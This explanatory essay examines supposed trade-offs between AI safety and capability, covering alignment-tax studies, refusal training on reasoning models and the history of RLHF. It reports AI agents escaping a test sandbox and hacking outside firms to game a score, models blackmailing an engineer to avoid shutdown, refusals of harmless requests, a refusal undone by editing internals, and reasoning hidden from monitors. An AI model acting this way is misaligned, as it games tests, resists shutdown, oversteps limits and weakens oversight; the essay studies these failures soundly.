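# False binaries in AI strategy: when safety, capability, cooperation and competition can be pursued together

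## What counts as a trade-off, and when a choice is falsely binary

AI strategy covers the choices companies and governments make about how fast to build artificial intelligence, how carefully, with whom and under what rules. Much of the debate presents these as choices between two goods, such as safety and speed, cooperation and competition, or regulation and innovation. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported a typical case for the news site Axios in September. Industry insiders told her that the race for AI supremacy "may be impossible to reconcile" with the push for safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said he does not believe anyone can scale AI safely. She contrasted him with President Trump, who sees a safe future for AI and does not intend to slow it down. So people who want full speed,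 as well as moderates seeking a middle way, can believe that safety and speed are compatible.

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what the systems can do, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power, so the systems that qualify change as the technology advances. Capability is how well a system performs tasks, whatever the purpose. Alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its developers and users intend. A highly capable system can be badly misaligned. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity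 test, which nobody at OpenAI had wanted them to do. Safety is broader than alignment because it also covers misuse by people and theft of the model.

Researchers do not all use "alignment" in this sense. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one usage in which a system is aligned if it does what we want it to do, so aligning it just means making it better at carrying out tasks. Alignment and capability cannot conflict under this definition because they are nearly the same thing, and someone who says there is no trade-off between them may be relying only on the definition.

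### Five plans, scored for safety and speed

Two goals trade off when none of the available options gives more of one without giving less of the other. Whether they trade off therefore depends on which options are available. The Nuffield Foundation's 2019 report *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* makes the same point about efficiency and privacy, which conflict in certain technologies that use personal data but not in every setting.

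To distinguish the claims, suppose a lab could choose among five plans, each scored out of ten for safety and for speed (how fast capability grows).

| Plan | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A: caution first | 8 | 2 |
| B: speed first | 2 | 8 |
| D: the present | 4 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 7 |
| E | 9 | 9 |

If the lab can choose only A, B or D, moving from D to A gains four points of safety but loses two of speed, while moving to B gains four of speed but loses two of safety. If it can also mix A and B, an equal mix gives (5, 5), which is better than D on both counts. So is any mix with between a third and two-thirds of the weight on A. D is therefore wasteful even if the only alternatives are A, B and mixes of the two.

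Adding C lets the lab move from D to C. This is a joint improvement, meaning a change that does better than the present on at least one goal and worse on neither. A move from A to C is not a joint improvement, because it gives up one point of safety for five points of speed. The trade-off curve is the set of options that nobody can improve on one goal without doing worse on the other. With C included, it runs from A through C to B, and D lies well inside it. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the lab could be safer without losing speed and both be right, if the one who says it could is describing D and the one who says it couldn't is describing C.

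"This plan serves both goals" can mean three things, each stronger than the last. It may mean only that the plan beats the present on both goals, as C and the half-and-half mix do. It may mean that no blend of the poles, A and B, can match the plan. This is also true of C, because a blend as safe as C must put five-sixths of its weight on A, which gives it a speed of 3 instead of 7. Or it may mean that the plan is safer than A and faster than B, which is true only of E. A is still safer than C, and B is still faster, so someone who cares only about safety should still prefer A to C. If E were available, the trade-off curve would shrink to that single point and no trade-off would remain. People who say that safety requires no sacrifice are usually claiming that a plan like E exists, and evidence for C does not support that claim.

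The test against blends is the least reliable of these in practice. Saying that C beats D, or that E beats A, requires only a ranking of the options on each goal. Comparing C with a blend requires that each point represent the same amount and that half of a measure deliver half the result, but a half-implemented safeguard may protect nobody.

Some goals are what economists call complements, meaning that more of one makes the other easier to get or more valuable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that difficulties with alignment may hold back capability itself, because labs cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems, whether for automated research or in products. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* argues that lasting innovation depends on safety and security in poorer states, which have fewer resources to absorb a shock. Both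 describe a mechanism, but neither supports it with measurements. Two goals can also be complements over only part of the range. Safety and speed rise together between D and C, but they stop doing so beyond C if E is unattainable.

"Zero-sum" describes parties more than goals. Two parties are in a zero-sum situation when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as when two labs bid for the same contract. The same two labs are not in a zero-sum game over an accident that would hurt them both. A false dilemma is an argument with a premise that leaves out an available option. "Race or stop" can be called a false dilemma because a lab could do neither. Proposing a third option for "Start training this model in January or don't" would be the opposite mistake, since those two options cover every possibility.

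### Four kinds of conflict

The Nuffield Foundation report separates true dilemmas, in which the values themselves conflict, from dilemmas in practice, which come from the limits of current technology, time and money. AI strategy needs to divide the practical dilemmas further, because missing knowledge, missing staff and a rival who will not wait need different solutions.

Some goals conflict by definition. Suppose a court uses an algorithm to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend, and wants it to be fair to two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people will reoffend, and in the second 20 will. The algorithm flags 80% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of its flags in each group are correct, so it treats the groups equally by those two measures. In the first group, 10 of its 50 flags are wrong, so it wrongly flags 20% of the 50 people who would not reoffend. In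 the second, 4 of its 20 flags are wrong, so it wrongly flags 5% of the 80 people who would not reoffend. The false alarm rate is therefore four times as high in the first group. No algorithm can equalise all three measures while the groups reoffend at different rates, unless it never flags anyone wrongly, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness comes first. The Nuffield Foundation report recommends public deliberation for such decisions and warns against relying on cost-benefit analysis alone, because contested value judgments can be hidden in the numbers.

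Other conflicts arise within a single system. The most accurate algorithms tend to be complex, which makes them hard for people to understand. Accuracy and explainability don't conflict by definition, and the report treats how much of one must be given up for the other as an open empirical question. It notes that researchers have begun to develop methods that add transparency without losing accuracy. The capability a lab gives up to make a model safer, which is part of what researchers call the alignment tax, is another example. The way to reduce these conflicts is research, which a lab can do by itself.

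Other conflicts are over shared resources. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to gain time for better security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted the announcement, and a commenter there, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Even when safety research does not damage capability research, the two draw on the same people, chips and time, so more for one leaves less for the other. A manager can change how these are divided, and a funder can pay for more people and chips but not more time.

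A single company faces its hardest conflicts when a step would benefit everyone if all took it but would put whoever moved first at a disadvantage. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing ahead regardless of what the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. According to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledge that no lab can ease off alone. Some months earlier, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) had reported that Anthropic, long known as the most safety-focused of the big labs, had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. More safety research inside one lab does not remove this competitive pressure. A rule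 that binds every competitor could remove it, provided the competitors can check that the others obey. The strength of this pressure depends on assumptions that formal models of AI races spell out.

One decision can involve several of these conflicts. Anthropic delayed because security and alignment work needed time, which is a resource problem, but the delay also created an incentive problem because rivals were only a few months behind. More staff might have shortened the delay, but only a rule that also applied to those rivals would have kept the competitive disadvantage small.

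### The case against binary framing

Complaints about false choices in AI policy are easy to find. The legal scholar Herbosch (2026), in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, objects to the idea that regulators must pick between safety and innovation. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, says the same of the quarrel between "accelerationists", who want rapid release of even very capable models, and "doomers", who want extensive testing first. Spelled out, the complaint needs four premises:

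1. The debate treats two options as the only ones and as excluding each other.
2. Some other option is a joint improvement on the present.
3. Whoever makes the decision can reach that option.
4. The binary framing is the reason they miss it.

It is possible to accept any of these and reject the next.

Leading participants already argue, to a fair extent, over options in between, which counts against the claim about how people debate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the question was never just whether to build AI but also how. He rejects a stop as infeasible and undesirable, but he wants to slow down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. *Views on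 AI Aren’t Binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, partly supports the claim. It documents a stereotyped split between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" researchers that still affects who trusts whom, but it also finds that researchers' actual views are far more varied than the split allows. The binary may therefore be more common in descriptions of the debate than among the people in it.

Not every two-way contrast is a fallacy. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, argues that "pro-tech versus anti-tech" describes safety advocates badly. She replaces it with a contrast from a 1998 book by Virginia Postrel, between dynamism (decentralised experiment and competition) and stasis (stability and central control). This contrast sorts policies without implying that anyone must side entirely with one or the other.

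It is harder to establish whether a joint improvement exists. To refute the premise that one does, a critic would have to show that every alternative either does worse than the present on one goal or is infeasible. Kokotajlo's view comes close to that, if he is right that nobody can scale AI safely. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) also treats the conflict as real. It argues that if AI is a race against a military adversary, national security requires moving as fast as possible, and the many powerful players who believe both the race and safety narratives are being incoherent. Frazier proposes spreading most AI tools quickly while holding back the most dangerous hacking abilities until hospitals, dams and banks can defend themselves. Because this delays the tools with those abilities, it counts as a joint improvement only if "speed" means the spread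 of useful AI over some years, and if he is right that a public backlash would otherwise hinder that spread.

A joint improvement can also fall far short of what is needed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction. But his *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He and Amodei can agree that C is better than D and still disagree about whether a safety score of 7 is acceptable.

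The same dispute affects who can reach the better option. If reaching it requires rivals' consent, the third premise fails for any single lab, and the petition's signatories say a real slowdown does require that consent. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a lab can take a smaller step alone. Amodei hopes such steps spread, because recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He admits that a leading company has more influence on others but also speeds up the field by being ahead. Where the premise fails, C is bad advice for a single lab but may still be the right target for a government or for the labs together.

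The remaining question is whether the framing itself is a cause. It isn't if decision-makers know about the better option and reject it for another reason, such as the pressure to earn a profit. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion for the cost of scaling AI over the next five years, and the labs must outpace their competitors to earn a profit on it. A board in that position might choose speed even if it knew all its options. The petition also supports this explanation, since its signatories clearly know about the third option and say that competition keeps their employers from taking it. To test whether the framing or the payoffs drive the decision, one would hold the payoffs fixed, change only the description of the choice and see whether the decision changes, which is how psychologists test for framing effects. If the decision stays the same, describing the choice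 better won't change what labs do, and the remedy has to change the payoffs, through a common rule or through the liability for unsafe products that some of Mills's optimists already count on.

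## Does making a model safer make it less capable?

A lab can check whether making a model safer makes it less capable by testing it before and after safety training. Researchers have been doing this since 2021, and their results range from a gain in capability to the loss of nearly half a model's reasoning score. The results differ partly because the training differed and partly because researchers do not all count the same things as a loss of capability.

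### Three costs with one name

People use "alignment tax" to mean at least three things, most commonly lost performance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a fall from 70 to 67 is a tax of 3 and a rise from 70 to 72 is a tax of −2. *SAVeR²* (2026) makes the same comparison for reasoning but counts any rise as zero tax, which hides any benefit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says in its definition that safety training will "inevitably sacrifice" general performance, which assumes what the experiments are supposed to find out. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

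The tax can also mean the extra staff time, computing power or delay that safety work requires, such as Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model. A method can have a high tax in this sense without making the model less capable, or the reverse. This sense is the closest to the one in models of AI races, where safety work slows developers down. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts how complicated a method is to implement as well as how much capability is lost, because developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits their existing training process.

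In both of those senses, the tax is what developers give up to get a safe version of the system, on the assumption that one exists. The tax can also mean the added difficulty of building an aligned system at all. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study, that aligning superintelligent models is still an unsolved problem. Benchmark scores don't measure that difficulty. One person may call the tax small because a chatbot lost a point on a maths test, while another may call it enormous because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Both could be right, because they are talking about different quantities.

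### How safety training takes capability away and adds it

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Safety training changes the same weights, or internal numbers, that store everything else the model has learned, so fine-tuning it on a few thousand refusals can overwrite some of what it learned before. Machine-learning researchers call this forgetting, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* treats the alignment tax, the capability a model loses through safety training, as a case of it.

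A model can also become less useful by refusing harmless requests. If its training examples pair violent words with refusals, it may decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. A maths test won't reveal this, because maths problems rarely look dangerous.

A model can score lower on a test because it withholds answers or because it has lost the ability to give them. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly. When researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They then suppressed a single internal feature associated with refusal, and accuracy recovered to 93%. The refusal had left the model's knowledge largely intact, but anyone able to alter the model's internals could also undo the refusal, which makes it a weaker safeguard.

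Training can also make a model more useful. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with a list of similar questions, because online text often continues that way. Fine-tuning it to follow instructions makes abilities it already has much easier to use. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) found that modest steps, such as prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, did not compromise the performance of large models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model then trains to produce the kind they prefer. People preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The training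 lowered some scores in reading comprehension and translation, but mixing ordinary pretraining text back in recovered much of the loss.

Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that RLHF made small models considerably less capable but improved larger ones on most language tests. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues (2024) again found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF worked best of the remedies they compared.

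These gains in usefulness came largely from teaching models to do what users ask, and a model that follows instructions better can also follow harmful ones better. So the early results show that alignment in the broad sense can make a model more useful, but they are weaker evidence about how training a model to refuse affects its usefulness.

### What refusal training did to reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model could learn to refuse harmful requests without reasoning worse. The researchers mainly studied s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, using one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal, while SafeChain supplies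 long reasoning before the answer. They tested the model's reasoning on competition mathematics, a broader set of maths problems and PhD-level science questions. To measure safety, they sent it 1,000 harmful prompts and had another model judge the answers.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
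| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain roughly halved the harmful answers and lowered the score by 7 points. Part of that smaller drop is based on little data, since the competition test has 30 problems and the fall from 40% to 30% on it means three fewer correct answers.

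The measured effect of safety training depends heavily on the baseline. The SafeChain version scores 7 points lower on reasoning than the model just before safety training. Compared with the model before reasoning training, it scores almost 16 points higher but gives harmful answers almost twice as often. The reasoning training had made the model less safe, and the safety training was meant to repair that damage. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in three reasoning models built from the same base, where the models that improved most on the science questions also gave harmful answers most often.

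SafeChain also does better than a blend of two other models. If a company sent a random half of its requests to the model without safety training and the rest to the DirectRefusal version, 30.6% of the answers would be harmful and the average reasoning score would be 47.9%. SafeChain is about as safe and scores 8 points higher, so a model's reasoning score depends on how a lab trains for safety as well as on how much safety it wants.

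The same dataset worked less well on the other two models. DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point on the science questions, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost 8 points and its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%, which is not a trade-off because safety didn't improve. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. Two datasets are too few to establish that, particularly since neither run mixed in reasoning problems to preserve the skill.

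The safety measure also has a weakness, because a model that refused every request would get the best possible score, zero harmful answers. Huang and colleagues treat asking what "the f word" is in Spanish as harmful, though a language student might reasonably want to know. Some of the measured safety may therefore be refusal of harmless requests.

The ranking of the two datasets reverses for training time. Training on DirectRefusal took about 10 minutes on eight high-end chips, while SafeChain took about 15 because its examples are longer. The five-minute difference is trivial at this scale, but it shows that a lab can sometimes reduce lost performance by using more compute for training.

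### Methods that reduce the loss

Researchers have tried two main remedies, changing the safety examples and restricting what the training can alter. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several of each. One method freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning and teaches the model to refuse by adjusting the rest. Another uses examples designed to activate safety knowledge the model already has. One team found that shorter chains of reasoning in the safety data gave a better balance between safety and capability, which is hard to reconcile with the large loss of capability from DirectRefusal's short ones. DirectRefusal may have done more harm because its line of thought was fixed as well as short, so the model practised the same few words 1,000 times. Huang and colleagues suggest that examples may also do less harm when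 they resemble what a model would write anyway, since SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model and DeepSeek32B lost the least from training on them.

At each training step, the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses a measure of performance on general material to estimate which part of the safety update would reduce that performance, then removes that part. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, reports results for two related methods. Niu and colleagues' method lowered performance by less than 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. Mou and colleagues' method, which confines safety training to a small set of adjustable directions, kept losses within 1%.

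*Alignment Pretraining* adds synthetic documents to a model's pretraining text, which requires no new algorithm, and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. *SAVeR²* first teaches a reasoning model to think about safety, then rewards it for solving moderately difficult problems whose answers a program can check. Problems that the model always solves or always fails would teach it little, because every attempt would earn the same reward.

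Losses of around 1% are small compared with the 31-point loss from DirectRefusal. They show that many models are not currently on the trade-off curve, just as plan D was not in the five-plan example. But the exceptions in mathematics and coding limit this conclusion, because labs now train those skills hardest.

### A geometric account

Young gives a mathematical account of when safety and capability conflict. A model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, or equivalently as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Safety training shifts that point. Young assumes that safety rises fastest along one direction and a given capability along another, with an angle α between them. He also assumes that training can shift the point by at most a distance B, because labs penalise large departures from a model's original behaviour.

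To find the most safety available for a given change in capability, draw the capability direction along the horizontal axis. The horizontal part of the shift is then the change in capability, ΔC. By Pythagoras's theorem, the vertical part can be at most √(B² − ΔC²). The safety direction points cos α across and sin α up, so each horizontal unit adds cos α to safety and each vertical unit adds sin α. Movement in any other dimension uses up the budget without affecting either goal. The greatest possible change in safety, ΔS, is therefore

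ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Using the whole budget in the safety direction gives the maximum, ΔS = B, and changes capability by B cos α. If α is 120°, for example, capability changes by −0.5B. Substituting this into the equation gives 0.25B from the first term and 0.75B from the second, which add up to the maximum, B.

| Angle | Capability change at maximum safety | Most safety with capability unchanged | Largest equal gain in both |
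|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | +0.5B | 0.87B | 0.87B |
| 90° | 0 | B | 0.71B |
| 120° | −0.5B | 0.87B | 0.5B |
| 180° | −B | 0 | 0 |

When the angle between the two goals is 120°, they partly conflict, but a lab can still get 87% of the maximum safety gain without losing any capability. Getting the last 13% would reduce capability by 0.5B. The lab could instead improve both safety and capability by 0.5B each, even though the goals conflict. Every gain on one goal requires a loss on the other only when the angle is 180°.

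Young writes that the trade-off vanishes at 90°. That is true for a lab that only wants to keep the capability it has. If it wants more, the two goals still share the budget, and raising capability by 0.6B leaves at most 0.8B for safety. A trade-off also remains at 60°, where training for maximum safety raises capability by 0.5B over the starting model, but using the same training for capability alone would have raised it by B.

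The paper's equation is sound, but its remarks about 0° have the sign backwards. When α is zero, the equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Young calls this case an "unavoidable" trade-off and later describes it as the hard case, in which each gain in safety brings an almost equal loss of capability. That description fits 180°. It would also fit 0° if ΔC stood for capability lost, but the paper defines ΔC as the change in a capability score, and its result on negative taxes depends on that definition.

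A related problem is that the paper's "tax rate" for a single capability equals cos² α, and squaring removes the sign. Angles of 60° and 120° both give 0.25, although maximum safety raises capability in the first case and lowers it in the second. The rate measures how strongly the two goals are linked, but a lab needs cos α itself to know whether to expect safety to reduce capability.

The experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku gives some support to the assumption that safety and capability are straight directions, since adjusting one refusal feature restored most of the correct answers. But *EvalSafetyGap* notes that evidence of this kind comes from particular model families and does not show that safety as a whole is a separable part of a model. A model's refusal to give out a bomb recipe may be one direction even if its honesty about its own mistakes is much more complicated.

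The assumption is also doubtful for capability. Young defines the capability direction by how a score responds to a very small shift from the starting model. A model trained thoroughly for a skill may already be near its peak score, where small shifts barely change the score and any large shift lowers it. The loss there grows roughly with the square of the shift, so if a shift of B lowers the score by one point, a shift of 2B lowers it by about four. Under the linear account, there would be almost no loss in either case. Young acknowledges that his results hold only near the starting model. A lab could check how far they extend by pausing safety training at several stages and plotting the capability lost against the size of the shift. A straight line would support the account, while a steepening curve would count against it. Existing results can't settle the matter, because the equation gives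 only the best achievable outcome and any worse one is consistent with it. Young does not claim those results as evidence.

His account predicts that accidental overlap between safety and capabilities will shrink as models get larger. Models store more features than they have dimensions, so unrelated features overlap a little by accident. If 40 capabilities have only accidental overlap with safety in a model with 4,000 dimensions, they add about 40/4,000, or 0.01, to the squared overlap. Under his assumptions, doubling the dimensions would halve that. Other overlap comes from the tasks themselves and would remain in a model of any size. Persuasive and manipulative writing both depend on modelling what a reader believes, and the chemistry needed to make a dangerous compound is partly ordinary chemistry. If the aim is to remove such knowledge from a model, some loss of capability is intended.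 Bai and colleagues' finding that larger models lost less capability fits the prediction, although greater size could have helped for other reasons.

### A safe score may not carry over to new situations

A small loss of capability is worth accepting only if the model really becomes safer, and safety tests can check this in only a limited range of situations. For example, nearly all the training against harmful behaviour for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, which had been enough while people mostly used models for chatting. But in fictional scenarios where the Claude 4 models acted as agents with access to tools such as email, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

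Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to reduce unethical behaviour, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their tests gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (word fragments) reduced it to about 1%.

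A very different dataset did equally well with only 3 million tokens. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate went back up to 19%.

The two datasets gave equally good results on the original test. On a broader automated audit, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while the advice data gave the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. After such narrow training, a good score on the test is also little evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

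Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though this material wasn't aimed at the test. In related experiments, the improvement from constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. So the final stage of training doesn't by itself determine how a model will behave in a new situation.

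The results of Kutasov and colleagues show how well different kinds of alignment training work, but do not show how much capability a model loses from it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured both in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The agents worked on small open models, and each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip. For every failure, the best method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and did so again on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods tuned to a single benchmark did not generalise.

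Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company's summary of the study, describes these fixes as improving safety "without degrading capabilities". The study's check was looser than that and could miss a small loss, because it rejected a method only if the trained model's range of statistical uncertainty on a test of knowledge, maths or instruction following lay entirely below the original model's range. It still ruled out several of the agents' methods and some of the ideas that experienced human researchers had proposed. The study is good evidence that labs can reduce familiar failures with little measured loss of capability, but weaker evidence about failures that nobody has yet built a benchmark for.

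Those are the harder problem in the most advanced models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, which was one of the better of the many methods Anthropic tried. Lindsey also points out that growing capability can make safety harder to check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers who read that reasoning for signs of trouble may see less of what the model is doing. His team is working on monitors that inspect the model's internal activity, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

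## Does safety research speed up capabilities?

Even if safety training barely reduces a model's capabilities, the research behind it may help labs build more capable models sooner. A capability spillover is a gain in general capability as a side effect of safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call such gains "capabilities externalities" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*.

A lab can measure an alignment tax on a single model, but measuring a spillover would require comparing the whole field's progress with and without a piece of research. The same method can produce both a tax and a spillover. Training on human feedback (RLHF) lowered some of GPT-3's test scores, which is a tax. If it also made chatbots attractive enough to draw billions of extra dollars into AI, it had a large spillover too.

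A capability is dual-use if people can use it for good or bad ends. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of systems that find software vulnerabilities, which help both defenders and attackers. Safety research can also advance such capabilities. In *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, one respondent worried that work on predicting new capabilities would also help people build dual-use ones, offsetting the safety benefit.

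### Human feedback, from safety research to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI systems on human judgements in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that this seemed the simplest plausible route to alignment. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. He wanted a working version so that researchers could study those failures and move on to harder methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

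Christiano's team completed its first version of RLHF for language models in 2019, and a follow-up seemed good enough for products. Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021. In late 2022, the company released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Two months later, the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

Christiano thinks his work did little to speed up capabilities, because safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to accelerate it, and because companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.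 He also argues that withholding a useful technique has a downside, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to invest when they noticed their mistake.

Oliver Habryka, replying under the post, argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano attributed the success mainly to the free, convenient chat interface and to the public not having noticed how good the models had become. He thought that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

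Christiano's and Habryka's estimates were closer than their rhetoric suggested. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, one to four weeks closer. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected a disproportionate share of the new money to go towards AGI and saw some chance of a much fiercer race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF brought AGI at least four to eight weeks closer.

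Neither man had a clean experiment to cite. OpenAI had released one model with supervised training and a successor with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons showing "real but modest" gains. But commenters noted that the successor might also have been trained on different data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was much less fit for sale than ChatGPT. Outsiders guessed that it had not been trained with RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

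Another critic argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair reply, but the defence then depends on what the head start achieved. He concedes that debate and similar methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they started working. For several years, the early work on RLHF therefore led to less progress on the harder problems than he had planned.

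The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, including the power to discover cheap ways of causing catastrophe, rather than the system escaping control. Alignment work, which he calls safety that the market supplies, makes AI easier to control and therefore easier to sell, and he says this speeds up commercial and military development. If he is right, a perfectly obedient model could still increase the danger, and safety funders should prefer work that companies have no commercial reason to do.

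### The case for a negative alignment tax

Other researchers treat the overlap between safety and capability as an opportunity. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay from the technology company AE Studio, assumes that labs will keep pursuing more powerful AI whatever safety researchers do. If so, labs are most likely to adopt safety methods that also make their models more capable. In the best imaginable case, a method would eliminate the risk of extinction and improve capability so much that no lab could compete without it.

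The essay offers RLHF as a weak early example, since all the leading labs use it, including some that seem to care little about alignment. It also cites rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. It credits this technique with improving the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 and with a fourfold safety improvement on a difficult jailbreak test. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it trained o1 that way. The essay calls the idea "fairly speculative" and says robust techniques of this kind do not yet exist.

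*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports how about 125 alignment researchers rated statements on a five-point scale. Around 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that has some probability of advancing capabilities, and around 65% disagreed that alignment and capability are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents greatly overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work.

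This is weaker support for a negative tax than it sounds. "Some probability" could mean one in a thousand, so a researcher who worries about spillovers could still reject the first statement. Roughly two-thirds of the respondents also seemed to favour pausing or slowing AI development. Berg and colleagues suggest that many respondents think capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment work adds little to it, which is close to Christiano's view. Nearly all the respondents were volunteers who answered a post on LessWrong, and most were under 30.

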